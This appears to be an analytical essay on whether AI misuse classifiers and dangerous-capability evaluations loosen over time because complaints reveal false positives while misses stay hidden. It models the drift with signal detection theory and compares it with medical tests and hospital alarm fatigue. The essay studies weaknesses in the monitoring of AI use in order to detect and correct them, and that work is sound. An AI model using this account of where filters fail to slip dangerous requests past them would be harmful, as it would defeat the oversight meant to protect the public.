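# Do AI safety evaluations loosen under pressure from false positives?

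## Two kinds of error in a safety test

AI developers run two kinds of safety check on their most capable models. Before release, they test whether a model could give serious help with, for example, a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Once customers have the model, developers use filters to block traffic that looks dangerous. Either check can produce a false positive, by flagging a harmless case as dangerous, or a miss, by letting a dangerous case through. Developers keep revising the rules and thresholds behind both checks. The question is whether those revisions tend to make the checks more lenient, since a false positive annoys somebody, while the company often never notices a miss.

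In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and its head of product management, Dianne Na Penn, acknowledged to Fortune (2026) that the new filters would at first block some benign requests. Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, then filed a bug report, which The Register covered in *It blocked us at 'hello'* (2026). The filter was firing on the first turn of essentially every session on Famulare's account, including one in which the only input was "hello!". Many other users also filed reports. But if the filter had passed a request that week from somebody who wanted help misusing a pathogen, that person would have had no reason to report the error.

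### Testing the model and filtering its use

The pre-release test is a dangerous-capability evaluation. A positive result means the model could give the serious help in question. Developers define serious help in a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes one threshold as a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. A higher threshold is a model that could stand in for the world-leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred people, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a novel weapon.

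A positive result brings the developer expense and delay. At the lower of those two thresholds, Anthropic's plan calls for filters, access controls for trusted users, bug bounties, continual attempts to break its own safeguards, and tighter security. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company cannot deploy a model that reaches the High level until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development, whether or not anyone plans to release it. Even when its models were only nearing the High threshold for biology in June 2025, OpenAI strengthened safeguards, expanded testing, brought in outside experts and added security controls. If the evaluation was wrong and the model was harmless, the developer has spent money and lost time for little benefit.

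If the evaluation instead misses a dangerous capability, the model is released without the safeguards it needed, and people may get hurt. Such misses are easy to make. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that an evaluation establishes only a lower bound on a model's capabilities, because a model that passes a hacking test can hack, but one that fails might have succeeded with better tools or more prompting. They cite OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of the buffer-overflow vulnerabilities (a common kind of memory bug) in one benchmark. When another team gave it better software scaffolding, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. Any threshold between 5% and 71% would have given a negative result in the first test and a positive one in the second.

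The filters are misuse classifiers, smaller AI systems that scan requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. Here a positive is a single flagged request or answer, so one classifier makes an enormous number of decisions, while a capability evaluation yields a handful a year. With Fable 5, a flag usually leads to a fallback, in which a less capable model answers instead. When Anthropic launched the model, it said this happened in under 5% of sessions. The Register cited an estimate of 18 to 30 million users, so even a small share is a lot of people. False positives affect these users first and then the company, through bug reports and lost goodwill, while misses harm third parties.

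A model's capabilities and its safety measures need separate tests. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) distinguishes evaluations of what a model can do before any safety measures from evaluations of whether those measures work. The team tested four models on questions about hazardous chemistry, then rewrote the questions as requests an attacker might make. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. The knowledge test alone could not have shown this difference. The team classified the models using a 60% threshold for knowledge, which it called arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55%, so it would have counted as a positive if the threshold had been 50%.

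The checks are also connected, because a positive result in the evaluation is often the reason for adding the filter. Anthropic's assessments indicated that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company therefore launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. This cautious assessment led to thousands of refusals for people asking about their lab results.

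All of these thresholds can change. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its framework too, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), after determining that an upcoming system called Astra might have reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity. Some thresholds are also not numerical. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in great detail in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and asks instead for a strong argument about risk. Somebody has to judge whether the argument is strong enough, and that judgement can shift without any change in the published text.

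### The detector and its criterion

Signal detection theory is the standard way to separate how good a test is from where its users have set the threshold. Calling a test "strict" or "lenient" blurs the two. Engineers developed the theory for electronic signals in the 1950s, and David Green and John Swets wrote a classic account of it in 1966. Researchers have since applied it to X-rays, airport scanners and much else.

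Safety tests rely on ambiguous evidence. Suppose a classifier gives each request a score, with higher scores for more suspicious requests. Harmless requests mostly score low and harmful ones mostly score high, but a graph of the scores would show two overlapping bell curves. In biology some overlap is unavoidable, because researchers and people who intend harm can ask about the same things. Anthropic's examples are live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they hope to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril, which scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

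Two quantities describe the detector. Discrimination, or d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in units of their common standard deviation. At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and the detector is useless. As d′ increases, the curves overlap less. The criterion is the point on the scale above which the detector flags a case. Engineers can move the criterion freely without changing d′.

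Changing the criterion changes the balance of errors. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with mammograms. A radiologist who calls for further checks whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 5% might catch 80 of every 100 cancers and alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2% would catch 95 cancers but alarm 50 healthy women. The radiologist would be no better at reading X-rays, since d′ is between 1.6 and 1.7 in both cases. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of true cases caught against the share of harmless cases flagged, for every possible criterion. Changing the criterion moves the detector along its curve, but reaching a higher curve requires a better detector.

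Swets and colleagues call the 2% bar the more "lenient" one because it requires less evidence to raise the alarm. People who write about AI safety tend to use "lenient" in the opposite sense, for a filter that lets more through.

So where should the criterion go? Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, derives the answer by comparing the expected value of the two responses. Flagging a request does damage if the request is harmless; passing it does damage if the request is harmful. Given the evidence, it pays to flag when the odds that the request is harmful exceed the cost of a false positive divided by the cost of a miss. Those odds depend on the evidence and also on the base rate p, the share of all requests that are truly harmful. Bayes' rule separates the two contributions. The best policy is to flag a request when its score is at least β times as likely to come from a harmful request as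 from a harmless one, where

β = [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false positive / cost of a miss].

With the harmless curve centred on zero and a standard deviation of one, the matching point on the scale is

c = d′/2 + (ln β)/d′.

The criterion for flagging should be higher when real threats are rare and lower when misses do more harm. Landy's example is the airport baggage screener, who faces both conditions. Almost no bag contains a bomb, but a miss may put one on the plane, while a false alarm means a longer search. Anthropic faced the same tension and favored flagging. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", in which the company sets its classifiers to flag requests it knows are probably benign so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5's cybersecurity filter than in any earlier launch.

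The formula requires a number for how harmful a miss is, and nobody has a good estimate. Whoever sets the criterion assumes a value, explicitly or not, and may assume one that is too low if most misses are never discovered.

The theory fits capability evaluations less well. A company tests only a few models a year, far too few to estimate two bell curves, and the share of models that are truly dangerous is hardly stable when each model is more capable than the last. The distinction between the detector and its criterion still applies, but the arithmetic is only worth doing for filters.

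### Ten harmful requests in ten thousand

Suppose a good classifier, with d′ = 3, screens 10,000 requests, 10 of which are harmful. Its criterion is set at 1.5, halfway between the mean scores of harmless and harmful requests. About 93% of the harmful requests score above the criterion, so the classifier catches about 9 of the 10. Only 6.7% of the harmless requests score above it, but there are 9,990 of them, so about 667 are flagged by mistake, and nearly 99% of all flags are false.

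The 99% is a result of the base rate, not evidence of a poor filter. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) gives a more extreme case. A surveillance system checks each person against 1,000 attributes and flags anyone who matches 15 or more. An innocent person has a half-percent chance of matching each attribute. Even with a threshold of 15 matches, the system would flag about 226 people in a city of a million innocent people.

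The table shows the same 10,000 requests at several settings. Rearranging the formula for β gives the last column, which is the number of false positives one miss would have to count as for that criterion to be the best choice.

| Discrimination (d′) | Criterion | Harmless requests flagged, of 9,990 | Harmful requests caught, of 10 | Implied cost of one miss, in false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
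| 3 | 0.73 | about 2,300 | 9.9 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 667 | 9.3 | about 1,000 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 227 | 8.4 | about 220 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 1 |
| 3.5 | 2.0 | 227 | 9.3 | about 420 |

A developer who thought a miss no worse than a false positive would set the criterion at 3.8, which would block almost no harmless requests and catch 2 of the 10 harmful ones. The halfway setting is right only if letting a harmful request through is about a thousand times as bad as blocking a harmless one, so it is less neutral than it looks. That ratio is surely too low for help with a biological weapon, and may be too high for a request to write crude malware.

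### What counts as loosening

Loosening changes the criterion so that more dangerous cases get through, while tightening changes it so that more cases are flagged, both dangerous and harmless. In the table, a developer who keeps the same classifier but moves the criterion from 1.5 to 2.0 has loosened it. Users would welcome the two-thirds drop in false positives, but they would be unable to tell that the expected number of misses had risen from about 0.7 to 1.6 per 10,000 requests.

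In the last row, the developer has also improved the classifier, from d′ = 3 to 3.5. False positives drop by exactly as much, and the filter catches as many harmful requests as it did at the start. Total flags come to about 236 in the first case and 237 in the second. Nobody could tell the two apart from the volume of flags or complaints, so a fall in flags does not by itself prove loosening. Proving it requires a count of misses on cases known to be dangerous. Flags can also fall without any change to the filter. If half of the harmless users left in frustration, flags would drop by about half.

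In August 2026 Anthropic announced that a retrained biology classifier had cut fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The company said the new version would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research, and was better at distinguishing benign queries from dual-use ones. Anthropic also moved the boundary to permit more requests. The criterion and the detector therefore changed together, and the announcement doesn't give a miss rate alongside the 85% figure.

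In its documentation for Fable 5.1, a later version, Anthropic defines a false positive as a use that the classifier is not intended to block. A virologist with a peaceful project is harmless, but as of August the biology filter blocked virology on purpose, so the refusal was not an error under that definition. Changing the intended scope can therefore change the false-positive count even if the filter blocks the same requests.

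There are four main views of what drives revisions to the criteria. The first is that criteria loosen because wrongly flagged users and developers complain, while misses go unseen. The second is that criteria tighten as well as loosen, so they need not drift steadily in one direction. The third is that false positives fall mainly because detectors get better at telling dangerous cases from harmless ones. The fourth is that competition between companies and pressure from governments change the criteria more than false positives do.

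## Why one-sided complaints would loosen a criterion

Criteria could drift towards leniency even in a company where everybody was honest and worried about misuse. It would be enough for the people who revise a filter to hear about false positives far more often than about misses. The mechanism has four steps:

1. The filter flags some requests and passes the rest. Users dispute some of the flags, and staff look into them.
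2. Hardly anyone looks at the passed requests. There are far more of them, and a user who got an answer has no reason to dispute it.
3. At the next revision, engineers change the rule so that the false positives they know about would pass. Some dangerous requests with similar scores now pass as well.
4. Almost no evidence of those new misses comes back, so nobody has grounds for reversing the change. The next round of complaints starts from the more lenient rule.

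Each revision can look harmless even when the combined effect is large. Suppose the classifier from the earlier example, with d′ = 3 and a criterion of 1.5, screens 10,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and each revision raises the criterion just enough to halve the false positives. The first revision would cut false positives from 667 to 333 and let through about 0.5 more harmful requests per 10,000 requests. Each of the next five would add fewer than one. After all six, there would be about 10 false positives, and the classifier would miss more than half of the harmful requests.

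Some institutions write the asymmetry into their rules. EU law requires automated checks of airline passengers' booking data for signs of terrorism and serious crime. Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar (2025), in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, describe two of the law's safeguards. A human must check every positive match, and the criteria should flag as few innocent people as possible. Both safeguards concern people the system flags, so a reviewer who follows them will find false positives but never a miss. A system with 99.9% accuracy would wrongly flag about 500,000 people a year. The general public may not mind much, since respondents in a survey of 1,550 adults in Finland accepted a false-positive rate of 14.7% for air travel. The pressure to loosen the criteria would then have to come from the people the system flags or the staff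 who process them.

A moderation system can leave many unsafe posts unflagged. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) examined 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky and judged 27 of them unsafe. Bluesky's moderation service had labelled only 6 of the 27, all automatically. Human moderators had caught none, since they usually review only content that somebody has reported or a system has flagged. The sample is small, and the annotators often disagreed about labels such as "rude". Still, a review that began with Bluesky's own labels would have missed the other 21 posts.

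On a social network, a bystander can see a harmful post and report it. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical study from Meta, shows that confirmed reports set a minimum on the number of misses. In its worked example, a platform removes a million posts and later confirms 140,000 that it had missed, so it cannot have caught more than 87.7% of violations. A private conversation with an AI model has no bystanders, so usually the only person who sees a dangerous answer is the one who asked for it.

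### How far the criterion would move

Let r be the visibility of misses, the fraction that the people who set the criterion ever learn of. If they weigh the errors they know about, and weigh each one correctly, then a miss counts on average for only r times its true cost. The cost of a miss is in the denominator of β, so β becomes β/r. The formula for the best criterion includes the term (ln β)/d′, so dividing β by r raises the criterion by

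ln(1/r) / d′.

The size of the shift depends only on how many misses are discovered and how good the detector is, not on the base rate or the true costs. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, derive the general rule for any mix of rewards and penalties and warn that a criterion is optimal only for a particular measure. The shifted criterion is optimal for a measure that counts only the errors people can see.

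Suppose staff learn of one miss in a hundred, so r = 0.01. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, and dividing it by 3 gives a shift of about 1.53, which moves the criterion from 1.5 to about 3.03. False positives fall from about 667 to 12 per 10,000 requests, while the miss rate rises from about 7% to 51%. The table shows the same calculation for other values of r.

| Visibility of misses (r) | Criterion | False positives per 10,000 requests | Miss rate | Misses per million requests | Misses noticed per million requests |
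|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 667 | 7% | 67 | 67 |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 417 | 10% | 102 | 51 |
| 0.1 | 2.27 | 117 | 23% | 232 | 23 |
| 0.01 | 3.03 | 12 | 51% | 514 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 3.80 | 0.7 | 79% | 789 | 0.8 |

As the filter gets worse from the top row to the bottom, actual misses increase almost twelvefold, but noticed misses fall from 67 to less than one.

The starting criterion of 1.5 was right if a miss is about a thousand times as bad as a false positive. If one false positive counts as one unit of harm, moving to 3.03 nearly quadruples the total harm from errors, from about 1,330 to 5,150 units per 10,000 requests. But anyone reading the internal figures would conclude that the filter had greatly improved. The harm from the errors that staff know about falls by about 90%, from 674 to 63 units, and precision, the share of flags that are correct, rises from 1.4% to 29%. Agarwal and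 colleagues write that precision is the figure platforms typically report.

With r = 0.01, staff would hear of one miss in every 1.5 million requests before the shift and roughly one in every 195,000 after it. Over 100,000 requests after the shift, there is a 60% chance that they would hear of none. A company with heavy traffic could eventually detect the increase, but it would then have to work out whether the filter had loosened or more people had started making harmful requests.

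The same r would raise the miss rate more for a weak detector than for a strong one. With a criterion starting halfway between the curves, r = 0.01 would raise the miss rate from 16% to 90% when d′ = 2, and from 2% to 20% when d′ = 4.

### What the derivation takes for granted

The exact shift depends on the two bell curves having equal variance. If scores varied more for harmful requests than for harmless ones, the criterion would still move up, but by a different amount.

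The derivation also assumes that the starting criterion was set by correctly weighing misses against false positives. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a deliberately large safety margin, so its filters may have started out too strict. If a filter starts at 0.73 and a miss is really as bad as a thousand false positives, raising the criterion to 1.5 corrects the filter as well as loosening it.

Users don't report every false positive, either. If only a fraction f of false positives comes to light, the shift becomes ln(f/r)/d′, which is zero when false positives and misses are equally visible. But a company can also find false positives without complaints by reviewing a random sample of its flags. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) calls this statistically simple. Counting misses is harder, because when only about 1 in 1,000 items is a misclassified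 violation, reviewers have to read many items. In the running example, a random sample of 1,000 passed requests would contain no misses 93% of the time.

The weakest assumption is probably that fear of misses is the only reason to flag anything. In the rule that Maniscalco and colleagues derive, the harmful side depends on the gap between the reward for a catch and the penalty for a miss. A hidden miss brings no penalty, but staff can sometimes confirm a catch, for instance when a blocked user's other requests make the purpose plain. If credit for confirmed catches makes up half of the gap, at r = 0.01 the criterion moves only to 1.73, and the miss rate rises to 10% instead of 51%. If that credit makes up a tenth of the gap, the miss rate rises to 22%. The criterion should therefore loosen much less at a company that praises its safety team for catches than at one whose team hears mainly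 from angry users.

Finally, the derivation leaves out deliberate correction. A company that knew r could cancel the whole effect by counting each known miss 1/r times. But calculating r requires the total number of misses, which nobody knows. The value of r also varies, because everyone may hear about a miss that leads to a publicised attack.

### Tests that look better than they are

Medical researchers call this gap in the evidence verification bias. It arises when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients who have already tested positive on an earlier one. Men with a low reading on the PSA blood test, for example, seldom get the biopsy that would show whether they have prostate cancer. Begg and Greenes published a standard correction for this bias in 1983.

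Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients scanned for cancer. The scan is abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy anyway, which finds cancer in 5. If the other 360 are like those 40, the scan missed about 50 cancers among the 400. The first row of the table shows what would happen if doctors biopsied only the patients with abnormal scans.

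| Patients whose biopsy results count | Cancers with an abnormal scan | Cancers with a normal scan | Apparent sensitivity (share of cancers caught) | Apparent specificity (share of healthy patients cleared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 with abnormal scans only | 50 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Those 75 and 40 with normal scans | 50 | 5 | 91% | 58% |
| All 500 (estimated) | 67 | 50 | 57% | 91% |

The scan misses 43% of cancers and clears most healthy people, but checking only the positives makes it look as if it catches every cancer and alarms every healthy person. Somebody who took the top row at face value would want a more lenient criterion. Likewise, a developer who reviews only flagged requests would lean towards loosening the criterion, even after reading the data carefully.

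The correction is fragile because it depends on a few known misses. If the 40 extra biopsies had found one cancer instead of two, the corrected sensitivity would have been 87% instead of 77%. Cronin and Vickers also re-examined a real study of a cervical cancer test on 435 women, which had reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. One known miss would have lowered that to 70%. The method also assumes that only the test result affects who gets checked. This would be a poor assumption for a misuse filter, where the known misses may be the ones that caused harm.

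Trained researchers have often overlooked the problem in their own work. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* collects several reviews of the medical literature. One found verification bias in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease, and another found it in 54% of 112 studies in major journals. A review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 found that 26% had a bias their authors had not recognised.

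### Paying to find out

Computer scientists study one-sided feedback under the name "apple tasting". Long, Helmbold and Littlestone (2000), in *Apple tasting*, describe a learner who must accept or reject each apple in a series, and who finds out whether an apple was good only by accepting it. For a misuse filter, flagging corresponds to tasting, because staff look into the flagged requests. (The translation is a little odd, since a dangerous request then plays the part of a good apple.)

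*Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple case of how one-sided feedback can hide mistakes. If exactly one kind of request is dangerous and nobody knows which, a learner with full feedback can pass everything until its first mistake, then flag that kind of request from then on. With one-sided feedback, a learner that passes everything keeps making the same mistake and never finds out. If instead every kind of request is dangerous except one, the learner can flag everything, see its first false positive, and make no more errors.

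This is a reason to launch with a strict filter and relax it later, as Anthropic did with biology queries on Fable 5. Staff can learn from whatever the strict filter flags, but each time it is loosened, they stop seeing another group of requests. In the running example, reviewers see about 9 of the 10 harmful requests when the criterion is 1.5, and 5 when it is 3.03.

The solution is to taste some apples that look bad. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) uses one of the original apple-tasting algorithms, which tastes a random sample of the apples it would otherwise reject. Some of these tastings will be mistakes, but they give the learner information it wouldn't get by rejecting the apples.

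Helmbold, Littlestone and Long put a limit on that price. Suppose a learner with full feedback would make at most M₊ false positives and M₋ misses. Their method converts it into an apple-tasting learner whose expected number of mistakes over T rounds is at most

M₊ + 2√(T × M₋).

If M₊ and M₋ are both 10, and there are 10,000 rounds, the limit is about 642 mistakes instead of 20. Because of the square root, the limit shrinks as a share of all decisions as the rounds increase, to about 0.6% after a million. A learner who never tastes a doubtful apple has no such guarantee, and may go on making the same mistake at the same rate forever.

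Better algorithms cannot fully make up for one-sided feedback. Raman and colleagues proved that even when some rule fits the data perfectly, the number of mistakes on many problems must grow with the square root of T, which never happens with full feedback. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) lets the learner choose which case to decide next, as an employer chooses which applicants to interview. This helps with some problems, but when no rule fits the data perfectly, the number of extra mistakes still grows at roughly the square-root rate, even for learnable problems.

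### Which error stays hidden

One-sided feedback can also make decisions stricter. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) considers judges who decide whether to grant bail. A court learns whether a defendant would have failed to appear only if the judge releases that person. The court can therefore see when a release was a mistake, but a defendant who was detained needlessly can never prove it. If judges learned only from the mistakes they could see, they would become stricter. The argument that AI filters drift towards leniency therefore depends on misses being the hidden error, which somebody has to check in each setting.

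Lakkaraju and colleagues also found a partial solution, which they call contraction. Judges differ in leniency, and a lenient judge's cases include outcomes that a strict judge's do not. Researchers can use those cases to estimate what would have happened under a stricter policy. With a misuse filter, the strictest version yields the most information. If a company keeps the requests flagged at launch and establishes which were dangerous, it can check how many of those a later, looser version would let through.

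Organisation theorists call a similar pattern the hot stove effect, after Denrell and March's 2001 paper *Adaptation as Information Restriction: The Hot Stove Effect*. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* explains that learners who avoid options they think are poor will correct their overestimates but not their underestimates. In the case of a filter, engineers estimate how dangerous a type of request is. If they overestimate the danger, the filter flags those requests, users complain, and the engineers find their error. If they underestimate it, the requests pass and no complaint reveals the error. Denrell extends the theory to learners who sample a disfavoured option less often without avoiding it entirely, so a few spot checks might not remove the bias.

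*The road not taken* (Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues, 2026) suggests that selective evidence alone is not always enough to sustain a mistaken belief. Participants drew balls from two identical bags, after practice draws arranged to make one bag seem better. They showed signs of a lasting false belief when the aim was to avoid losses, but not when it was to win money. It's hard to say which of these a safety team's work resembles more.

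### Unequal scrutiny of evaluations

Even without thousands of annoyed users, a positive result in a dangerous-capability evaluation gives the developer a reason to look for mistakes, because it means delay and expense. The developer might check whether the test question was in the training data, or whether the grading script counted refusals as answers. A negative result might contain just as many errors, but the developer has less reason to search for them because the launch can go ahead.

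Suppose a developer runs 100 evaluations, 20 of them on dangerous models, and each has a 10% chance of giving the wrong answer. On average, they catch 18 of the dangerous models, miss 2, and flag 8 harmless ones. If the developer then repeats only the positive evaluations with an equally good, independent test and drops any result that the repeat does not confirm, false positives fall from 8 to 0.8, but misses rise from 2 to 3.8. The published threshold stays the same, but rechecking only the positives loosens the criterion in practice, because a model now has to test positive twice to be flagged.

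If the developer instead repeated all 100 evaluations and settled disagreements with a third test, it would end up with about 2.2 false positives and 0.6 misses. That would take more than four times as many extra tests.

Checking alarming results for errors first can be sensible. Agarwal and colleagues propose a check on whether a platform has missed its own accuracy target. When the check flags a miss, they advise staff to suspect mismatched records first, since that is the most likely explanation. To compensate, they say staff should describe a case with a clean result as unexamined rather than treat it as good news. They also point out that the audited organisation controls the sample size and most of the other settings, and that a smaller audit produces fewer findings.

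Rechecking a reassuring score can reveal a lot, as it did with GPT-4 Turbo's low score on the hacking benchmark. That case does not show that OpenAI would have treated a high score differently. Finding out would require a developer's log of repeated evaluations, including the first result of each. If developers repeat positive evaluations much more often than negative ones of similar quality, their scrutiny is unequal.

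### What would refute the argument

If one-sided complaints drive revisions to a filter, each new version should miss more dangerous cases than the last. A company can test this most directly with a held-out set of known dangerous examples, which it keeps from the people who tune the filter. If false positives fall over several revisions while the miss rate on this set stays level, the argument is wrong about that filter. The set has to stay relevant as attackers change their methods.

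If one-sided complaints drive revisions, criteria should loosen after waves of complaints and tighten mainly after a miss becomes public. A company that regularly tightened its filters without such an incident would be a counterexample, unless it was deliberately correcting for hidden misses. Criteria should also loosen most where detectors are weak and misses are hardest to see. If they loosened no more for private AI conversations than for public posts, with comparable detectors, then the visibility of misses would not have the effect that the derivation predicts.

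A single loosening after a wave of complaints would be weak evidence either way, because a company correcting an overcautious launch would also loosen its criterion at that point.

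## What studies of hospital alarms show

Nurses deal with many false positives, and researchers have counted the alarms, filmed nurses' responses and interviewed them. A bedside monitor tracks a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a reading crosses a limit. Most alarms need no action. The effect on the people who have to listen to them is usually called "alarm fatigue".

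The term "alarm fatigue" mixes two effects. A nurse may respond slowly, or not at all, to an alarm whose settings haven't changed, or somebody may widen the alarm's limits, mute it or switch it off. Only changing the settings changes the criterion for raising an alarm. At an AI company, a reviewer who skims flagged conversations out of boredom is like the slow nurse, while an engineer who raises the classifier's threshold is like the person who widens the limits.

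Research on alarm fatigue often blurs the difference between staff becoming desensitised to alarms and staff changing the alarm settings. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications and found that many didn't formally define alarm fatigue. Some described it as desensitisation or emotional strain, and others included turning alarms down or off. The publications used 27 different methods to measure it, 16 of them questionnaires. A high score on a questionnaire about tiredness and irritation doesn't show that staff have changed an alarm limit.

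### How many alarms are false

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. Four nurse scientists checked all 12,671 alarms for six types of abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient's monitor produced 5,725 of those alarms. Even if all 5,725 were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

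In the study, 88.8% of the alarms were false, partly because real emergencies are rare. Real misuse is also rare, which helps explain why 99% of the misuse filter's flags were false. The nurses examined only moments when an alarm had gone off, so the study doesn't include a count of emergencies that the alarms missed.

Many of the false alarms came from a poor detector. In 91% of the false alarms for a stopped heart, a heartbeat was clearly visible on at least one of the seven available traces. Software that used all seven traces could have avoided many of these without changing the alarm limits.

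The hospital changed some settings anyway. It silenced the alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm, which had sounded 4,361 times that month and was false 95% of the time. Guidelines advise against treating this rhythm, and none of the alarms coincided with a cardiac arrest call. The change replaced the hospital's own stricter setting with the manufacturer's default, a silent message.

Drew and colleagues were more careful with ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can be fatal. Guidelines recommend treating it in hospital only if it causes symptoms and lasts at least 30 seconds. After excluding one patient whose implanted device kept ending the episodes, the team counted 168 true alarms, and only 12 of those episodes lasted that long. All 12 were life-threatening, so the team rejected a 30-second delay before the alarm as too extreme. A 10-second delay would have removed 85%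 of the true alarms and still caught all 12 emergencies. The sample was small, since the 12 episodes came from only six patients, but the team did check the proposed delay against known dangerous cases.

### Slower responses to the same alarm

For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours and recorded 5,070 alarms. Nurses there needed a physician's order to change the alarm limits, so the study mostly measures how quickly they responded, not whether they loosened the settings.

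No action was needed for 87% of clinical alarms in intensive care and 99% on the general ward. Yet about three-quarters of the intensive care alarms were accurate, so in many cases the reading had crossed the limit but didn't matter for that patient. Changing the limit or adding a delay can remove such alarms, but a better sensor can't. Misuse filters have the same problem when a virologist with peaceful aims asks a question that really is about a dangerous virus.

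Bonafide and colleagues then looked at alarms that went off while no clinician was in the room, grouped by how many non-actionable alarms the same patient had produced in the previous two hours. The table gives the response times they estimated with a statistical model, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care, minutes | General ward, minutes |
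|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 (1.9–3.8) | 7.7 (6.3–9.1) |
| 30–79 | 5.3 (4.0–6.7) | 11.5 (9.6–13.3) |
| 80 or more | 8.5 (4.3–12.7) | 15.6 (11.0–20.1) |

Estimated response times tripled in intensive care and doubled on the ward. In the raw ward figures, however, the median response time was 8.3 minutes after 80 or more alarms, slightly shorter than the 9.8 minutes after fewer than 30. But a quarter of the alarms in the busiest group went unanswered for nearly an hour or longer. Nurses apparently still answered many alarms quickly and left others for a very long time.

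Alarm fatigue could explain this, but so could workload, since a patient who sets off many alarms may also need more care. The sample was too small to adjust for workload. The nurses may also have learned, correctly, that a particular patient's alarms meant little.

Other evidence is thin. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016) found only one other study that related alarm load to response time. In that study, nurses took about 58 seconds to respond to the patients with the most alarms and 45 seconds for those with the fewest, but exposure to false alarms in particular made no detectable difference. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms at three Swedish hospitals. Staff slowed down mainly on low-severity alarms, where about five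 extra alarms an hour added one second to the median confirmation time. They confirmed high-severity alarms after a median of 11 seconds, and it took an extra 128 alarms an hour to add one second to that.

False alerts did not seem to slow air traffic controllers down. Their software issues a conflict alert when two aircraft may be about to get too close. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) looked for a "cry wolf" effect, in which people ignore true alerts or respond late because so many others were false. Some aircraft collisions had been partly blamed on this effect. The study examined radar tracks around 497 alerts from five facilities, 47% of which were false. Facilities with more false alerts had no more missed or delayed responses to true ones, and no more cases of aircraft getting too close. Controllers had often acted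 before the alert.

Comparing five facilities could easily miss a modest effect. But controllers may plausibly differ from nurses because they are already watching the aircraft on radar, so an alert adds to what they can see for themselves. On the children's ward, the message on a nurse's phone gave only the room number and the word "monitor". If this explanation is right, a misuse reviewer who can read the whole flagged conversation should be less prone to the cry-wolf effect than one who sees only a score.

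Unanswered alerts are also a poor measure of neglect. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts at high-altitude control centres were nuisances. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, which covered several types of alert, found that controllers did not respond to most alerts and that many alerts were very brief.

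None of these studies tests whether criteria loosen. They measure what people do when the settings stay the same.

### Nurses who change the settings

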